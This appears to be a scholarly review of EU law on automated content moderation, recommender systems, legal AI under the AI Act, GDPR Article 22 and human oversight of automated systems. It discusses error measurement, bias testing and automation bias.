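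Schwemer would therefore also consider the number of decisions and how much harm each error does. A platform might reasonably accept more false positives when looking for child abuse material, because missing an item does grave harm while delaying a lawful post does little. In copyright, he points out, money can often compensate for a missed infringement, and this is a reason to tolerate fewer wrongful removals.

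### Can anyone measure the errors?

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, propose that platforms report precision, the share of removed items that they were right to remove, and recall, the share of unlawful items that they caught. They show why accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor substitute. Their simple keyword filter for toxic comments was nearly 95% accurate on about 1.7 million comments but found only a third of the toxic ones. Its accuracy was high because most comments were harmless and the filter left them alone.

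To estimate recall, people have to look for violations among everything the platform left online. Wei and colleagues reduce this work by using software to sort the items into groups by how likely they are to break the rules. People then check a sample from each group. In their simulation, the best version saved up to half the human checks that random sampling required.

This is a good answer to the objection that nobody can know a platform's error rate, and Schwemer recommends random samples. But precision, which is 99.97% for Platform A and 97.1% for Platform B, has the same weakness as the overall error rate in the table. To reveal the problem, reviewers would have to examine likely parodies separately. They would also need to know copyright law, which makes the job harder than labelling toxic comments.

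The reporting rules have improved since Schwemer wrote. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, note that the Commission's 2024 reporting template has platforms report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, and the method behind each figure. The template still leaves "accuracy" undefined. If a platform counts a decision as accurate unless a complaint overturns it, the platform can improve its score by upholding fewer complaints.

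Schwemer had pointed out that complaints understate errors, because many users never complain. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, make use of this. If complaints are only part of the total, then successful complaints set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. They call the number of removals D, the number reversed on complaint R, and the error rate the platform promised not to exceed b. They also allow for a share ε of reversals that were not real admissions of error, such as goodwill gestures. The platform has missed its target if

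(1 − ε) × R / D > b.

In their example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals, reverses 47,000 of them and has promised an error rate of at most 3%. It has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were not genuine. The test is easy to run and needs no sample, but it can only show that a platform has missed its target. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to promise a maximum in advance, so there may currently be none to test. And the test can miss the problem in the table, because neither platform would exceed a 3% limit even if all 300 users on each complained and won.

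*Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues instead that moderation should aim mainly for legitimacy rather than accuracy. Moderation is legitimate when people have good reason to accept how the platform uses its power. Easy cases call for quick and accurate decisions, but in hard cases people reasonably disagree about the right answer, so the priority is for the platform to explain itself and let users take part.

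This is a fair criticism of any model that treats every decision as either right or wrong, and parody produces many hard cases. But Article 17(7) protects lawful uploads, so removing a lawful parody breaches it even if the platform explains the removal well. Both approaches would separate the hard cases from the easy ones. Schwemer suggests that a platform could make a doubtful upload less visible until an expert has decided, instead of removing it at once.

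### Complaints and the first decision

Schwemer's main conclusion is that complaints and transparency rules do not directly affect errors in the first decision. They limit the damage afterwards, with varying success. For example, a parody of current news may have lost its audience by the time the platform restores it.

According to the Commission, users contested 165 million decisions of all kinds through platforms' complaints systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. The reversals benefited those users, but they also mean that platforms got a very large number of first decisions wrong by their own later judgement. The 30% is not a general error rate, since people who complain are not a random sample. Rebecca Tushnet, in a chapter of *From the DMCA to the DSA* (2024), edited by Quintais, points to evidence that demographic factors strongly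 affect who is willing to appeal.

Complaints can still improve later decisions if a platform uses the decisions it reverses to correct its filter. Schwemer claims only that this does not happen automatically. He gives more weight to human involvement before removal, citing YouTube, which had fewer reviewers during the Covid-19 pandemic and acknowledged removing more content that might not have broken its rules.

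American experience also casts doubt on complaints as a remedy. In another chapter of the same book, Eric Goldman and Schwemer examine the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which lets a user send a counter-notice asking a platform to restore a removed item. The platform can then restore it without risking liability, but it doesn't have to, and it doesn't have to tell the user about the removal. Users can sue people who send abusive takedown notices, but since a 2004 appeal ruling they have had to show that the sender actually believed the notice was wrong, and they almost never have such evidence when they sue.

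The DSA is firmer. It requires platforms to explain removals, handle complaints and suspend people who often send manifestly unfounded notices. But Goldman and Schwemer doubt that it will necessarily work better. A proper review may cost more than a single user is worth to the company, so the company has a reason to comply as cheaply as possible.

Better filters would improve the first decision directly, but copyright may also make them harder to build. In *Algorithmic propagation*, a 2022 blog post, Thomas Margoni, Quintais and Schwemer asked whether property rights in data make moderation tools more biased. Developers have to copy large amounts of material to train such tools, and rightholders can often refuse permission. If developers then use whatever is free or easy to license, they train the tool on an unrepresentative sample, and it may reproduce that sample's biases when it screens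 uploads. This risk is plausible, but the post doesn't measure how much bias arises this way.

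## Recommender systems, legal AI and human oversight

Platforms use software to promote content as well as to remove it. A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or songs to show someone, and in what order. Netflix claimed in 2015 that its system influenced what people chose to watch for about 80% of the hours they streamed, and YouTube said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing time. In *Recommender Systems in the EU* (2021), Schwemer cites both figures and observes that companies had until then treated the legal side of these systems mainly as a data protection issue.

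### Recommender systems

Much of what platforms did about harmful recommendations was voluntary. YouTube, for example, announced in 2019 that it would recommend less borderline content and misinformation. The Commission's 2020 draft of the DSA would have made part of this responsibility a legal duty. Very large platforms would have to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They would also have to offer at least one option that did not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone wants.

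Schwemer found the draft DSA's rules on recommender systems vague because they did not define the main parameters or make clear whether platforms had to disclose who else could influence them. Spotify, for instance, had begun letting rightholders influence its recommendations in 2020, although the rules would not cover it because it supplies the music itself. Platforms could also comply by giving a general description in their terms, which would not tell users why they saw a particular video.

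Schwemer also asked why smaller platforms should be exempt from these rules. The final law is partly in line with his view. Article 27 of the DSA extends the transparency duty to all online platforms except those run by small companies, and requires them to give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. It doesn't expressly require them to name third parties with influence. Article 38 keeps the requirement to offer an option without profiling, but only for very large platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor had wanted profiling to be off by default. The legislature didn't require this, so people who never change their settings may still get a profiled feed.

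Verfassungsblog's *Algorithm Centrism in the DSA's Regulation of Recommender Systems* (2022) criticises the focus on algorithms and argues for more attention to the recommendations themselves and to users' behaviour. This is a fair objection to Article 27, since a list of criteria reveals little about what people see. The yearly risk assessments for very large platforms better address this objection because they cover the effects of recommender systems, including the spread of lawful but harmful material such as disinformation. Platforms may have to adapt their systems in response.

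The draft AI Act did not list entertainment or shopping recommenders as high-risk. Schwemer found it more surprising that the list left out content moderation software, whose errors can harm free expression. Parliament later proposed adding the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final Act leaves them out.

A search tool for court judgments also ranks information. The DSA's recommender rules don't apply to it, because it isn't an online platform, but the AI Act might apply if a judge uses it.

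### Which legal software is high-risk

Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini (2021), in *Legal AI Systems in the EU's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act*, found that the Commission's draft combined a very broad definition of AI with a very narrow high-risk category for courts. The definition listed machine learning, logic-based methods, statistics and search techniques, and the authors struggled to think of a program that fell outside it. Even software that followed rules a lawyer had written could count as AI.

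The final Act dropped the list and instead defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output. A recital excludes software that only executes rules written by people, but older expert systems, which reason from a store of legal knowledge, may still count as AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the July 2026 amendment to the Act, includes expert systems in a new list of AI types used for approving outside assessors.

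The definition matters less than the high-risk list, because only listed systems face the strictest duties. The only use the draft listed for courts was helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts. The draft did not define "judicial authority", so it was unclear whether the term covered prosecutors, arbitrators or the complaint boards common in Scandinavia.

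The word "and" caused a bigger problem because, read literally, it limited the category to tools that did all of these things. Schwemer and his co-authors doubted that any such product existed. A court might instead buy separate tools that together did the same work, and it was unclear whether any of them would be high-risk. The authors therefore suggested reading the category in light of its purpose, to protect fair trials from bias, error and opacity. It could then include a search tool whose results might influence a judgment.

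The draft also excluded purely administrative tools, but it is hard to tell which tools those are. Software in 364 Polish courts randomly assigns cases to judges once a day. This is an administrative task, but a hidden fault in the software could affect who decides a case.

Under the draft AI Act, a tool's classification depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a company marketed a case-law search tool only to law firms, the tool would probably not be high-risk, even if a judge relied on it. If the company advertised the same tool to courts, it would meet the first part of the test. Schwemer and colleagues concluded that the provider defines the purpose unilaterally. But if the tool places an important precedent on the fifth page of results, the losing party suffers the same harm regardless of how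 the tool was advertised.

The final Act resolves some of their questions. Point 8 of Annex III, the main high-risk list, now also covers systems used on a court's behalf and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. Classification still depends on intended purpose, but under Article 25 anyone who changes a tool's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A court that used the law firms' tool to decide cases might therefore become its provider. The original company would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its tool into a high-risk system. In that case, the court could be responsible for software it can't inspect.

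Under Article 6(3), a listed system, even one made for courts, isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task, unless it profiles people. A recital gives searching through files as an example of such a task. The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies and has to document its assessment. Search tools, which Schwemer and his co-authors wanted to classify as high-risk, are therefore among the most likely to be exempted. Their argument about ranking is still a good reason to refuse the exemption, because judges can't apply precedents they never see.

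### Checking the data or the results

The draft AI Act required the data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini thought this was impossible to verify for modern language software. Developers first train a model to predict missing or following words in text, then adapt it to a task such as sorting legal documents. The training text may run to billions of words in hundreds of languages, which is too much for anyone to check. Even a curated source such as Wikipedia may contain errors and bias.

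They proposed regulating the model's behaviour as well, or even instead, by measuring whether its outputs are biased against protected groups. This catches bias that isn't visible in the data, since a model can amplify a small imbalance or pick up a misleading correlation.

Article 10(3) of the final Act softened the standard, requiring data to be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. This deals with the impossibility of guaranteeing error-free and complete data, but leaves providers and regulators to argue about how much checking is enough. The legislature kept the duties on data rather than replacing them with output tests.

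FairLex, a 2022 benchmark that Schwemer built with five co-authors, is an example of output testing. It uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court and Chinese criminal courts. The team trained language models on tasks such as predicting the outcome of a case, then compared their performance across groups defined by attributes such as gender, age, region and language. Performance often differed between groups, and none of the training methods meant to reduce the gaps did so consistently. The models predate ChatGPT, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current systems, but the same comparison can be run on newer ones.

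Output tests still need someone to decide what counts as unfair. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the tool fails. Selecting one more woman would have closed the gap. The employer might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed thresholds. A failed test is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

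Testing for bias may also require sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, which the GDPR tightly restricts. The draft gave providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, and Schwemer and his co-authors welcomed this. The 2026 amendment extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, under strict conditions. One is that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work. This makes output testing more practical but doesn't oblige anyone to do it.

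### Who has to supervise the software

Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini considered Article 14 of the draft AI Act, on human oversight, far more detailed than earlier EU rules. It required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could understand, monitor, override and stop them. It did not require the organisations using the systems to have anyone do so. Those organisations had to follow the provider's instructions, which might call for oversight, but Schwemer and his co-authors found no clear duty to perform it.

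A leaked draft of the Commission's proposal contained rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and specified that the person in charge could decide not to use the system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission removed these words before publication, even though an overseer who fears for their job is unlikely to overrule an expensive system often.

Article 26(2) of the final Act largely closes the gap. As Laux and Ruschemeier note, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them as needed. Courts that use high-risk systems must therefore do so too. The Act does not restore the protection against negative consequences, though "authority" and "support" could arguably require some of it.

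These duties don't apply yet. They were postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include the administration of justice. The later date of August 2028 is for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before December 2027 are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If courts count as public authorities here, as seems likely, an AI system already used in a court could run for almost four more years without meeting the requirements.

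The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and slow preparations in member states as reasons compliance had become harder than expected. The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office new powers over some systems built on general-purpose models, but leaves the administration of justice to other authorities.

### When a recommendation counts as a decision

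Article 22 of the GDPR is already in force, but it restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Official guidance says the employee's involvement must be meaningful, but what counts as meaningful is open to dispute.

In *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, Davis and Schwemer (2023) argued that a process can contain several decisions, and that a score or recommendation can be one of them. A human's final decision stays outside Article 22, but an earlier automated step may fall within it if that step has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Binns and Veale (2021) had already identified the difficulties that multi-stage processes create for Article 22 in *Is That Your Final Decision?*.

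The text gives Davis and Schwemer some support. A recital states that a decision "may include a measure", which suggests that the legislature didn't mean only formal rulings. They also argued that a narrow reading would defeat the article's purpose, because companies could avoid it with a token employee. The obvious objection is that their reading makes the word "solely" pointless, but they replied that the word still excludes any step to which a person contributes.

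The Court of Justice soon considered this question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Its Advocate General had advised that a credit score could itself be a decision if the bank gave it paramount importance. The Court held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision (Baum and Laux 2026, *Constitutive vs. Corrective*). This supports Davis and Schwemer's main argument, although a credit score is a stronger case than most legal software.

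Their example was a search tool that helps a public employee decide on a welfare claim by finding similar past cases. If the employee reads those cases and reaches an independent view, the list of results probably isn't a decision. If the office expects staff to follow the outcome in most of those cases, the list practically settles the claim and Article 22 may apply.

Davis and Schwemer thought their approach would remove the need to ask whether human involvement was meaningful. This seems too optimistic, because how much a recommendation affects someone depends on how closely staff follow it. A court would still have to examine what the staff do. *When is a decision automated?*, which examines automated systems in migration and asylum, proposes moving beyond the concept of "automated decisions" and adding a more detailed classification to the existing protections. That might describe mixed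 processes better, but people can already invoke Article 22 in court.

### Four kinds of human involvement

In their 2025 Verfassungsblog post, "A Warm Body in the Loop", Schwemer and Koivisto compare how different EU laws involve people in automated processes.

| Kind of involvement | Main examples | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | AI Act, Article 14 | A person supervises a system and can override or stop it |
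| Intervention | GDPR, Article 22 | A person steps in when the law permits an automated decision |
| Review | DSA, Article 20; copyright directive, Article 17 | A person reconsiders a decision after a complaint |
| Limits on automation | GDPR, Article 22; AI Act, Article 5 | The law keeps a task for people or bans the use of AI for it |

The rules differ most in timing. An overseer may be able to prevent a wrong decision, while a reviewer gets involved only after it has taken effect. A duty to review complaints also implies that a platform may automate every step before the complaint.

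Schwemer and Koivisto argue that lawmakers have assumed too readily that a person makes an automated process safer. They criticise the AI Act for presuming "almost superhuman capacities" in overseers, who must monitor a complicated system, notice faults, interpret its output and know when to stop it. They also warn against preferring human decisions simply because they are human, which could protect bad habits and prevent useful automation. They think researchers need to establish where in a process a person helps and what expertise that person needs, with decision quality as one possible benchmark.

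They suggest that EU lawmakers could bring the scattered rules together and agree on common definitions of oversight, intervention and review, which laws for particular sectors could then use. They acknowledge that this would not settle when people should stay involved. Common definitions would still make it harder to present a complaints desk as supervision. They saw the EU's simplification of its digital laws as an opportunity to do this. The July 2026 amendment added definitions of small and mid-sized companies to the AI Act, but none of human oversight.

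### Automation bias and the overseer's position

Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, supports much of this criticism. The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that its causes include tiredness, workload, poor training and screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload and most of the training. A warning from the provider won't help much if a court gives its staff two minutes per case. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty, and they think Article 26 can already be read that way.

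Enforcement would be difficult even then. A single mistake rarely proves automation bias, because the overseer might have made the same mistake without the machine. Investigators would need many decisions and a reliable record of the correct answers. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that no such independent record exists in legal proceedings, since only another legal procedure can establish whether a judgment was right. This makes decision quality a problematic benchmark in courts.

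Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. And they cannot detect some errors. A judge can check whether the listed cases are relevant, but knowing about automation bias doesn't help the judge identify a case that the search tool left out.

Melanie Fink, whose research appears in Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, suggests giving people tasks they do well. She thinks people are poor at checking algorithms' accuracy but can listen to those affected by a decision. This is a better reason to have humans review complaints than the hope that they will catch most errors, though reviewers need enough time to listen.

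Baum and Laux describe a person's position in the process more precisely. A person is a gate if the process can't produce a decision without them, and a switch if it runs by itself but they can change or stop it. An employee who has to click "approve" on every benefit decision is a gate, but provides no real oversight if they approve everything without reading it. On their account, the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require a gate, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires a switch who is prepared and able to intervene.

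This supports Schwemer and Koivisto's complaint that a person's presence proves little. It also exposes a difficulty for courts, because a judge who uses AI to prepare a judgment is a gate, since there is no judgment without the judge, but may also be the only overseer. Baum and Laux warn that combining the roles can reduce the distance that oversight needs. They suggest having someone else look for patterns across many decisions. A court could arrange this without letting that person interfere in individual cases.

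Their terms fit complaint review less well. They distinguish a switch that works before a decision takes effect from periodic checks that improve later decisions. A reviewer who restores a wrongly removed video fits neither, because the removal has already taken effect and the reviewer is correcting it. Schwemer and Koivisto's category of review describes this work better, so common EU definitions would need to specify when a person acts as well as whether the process can run without one.
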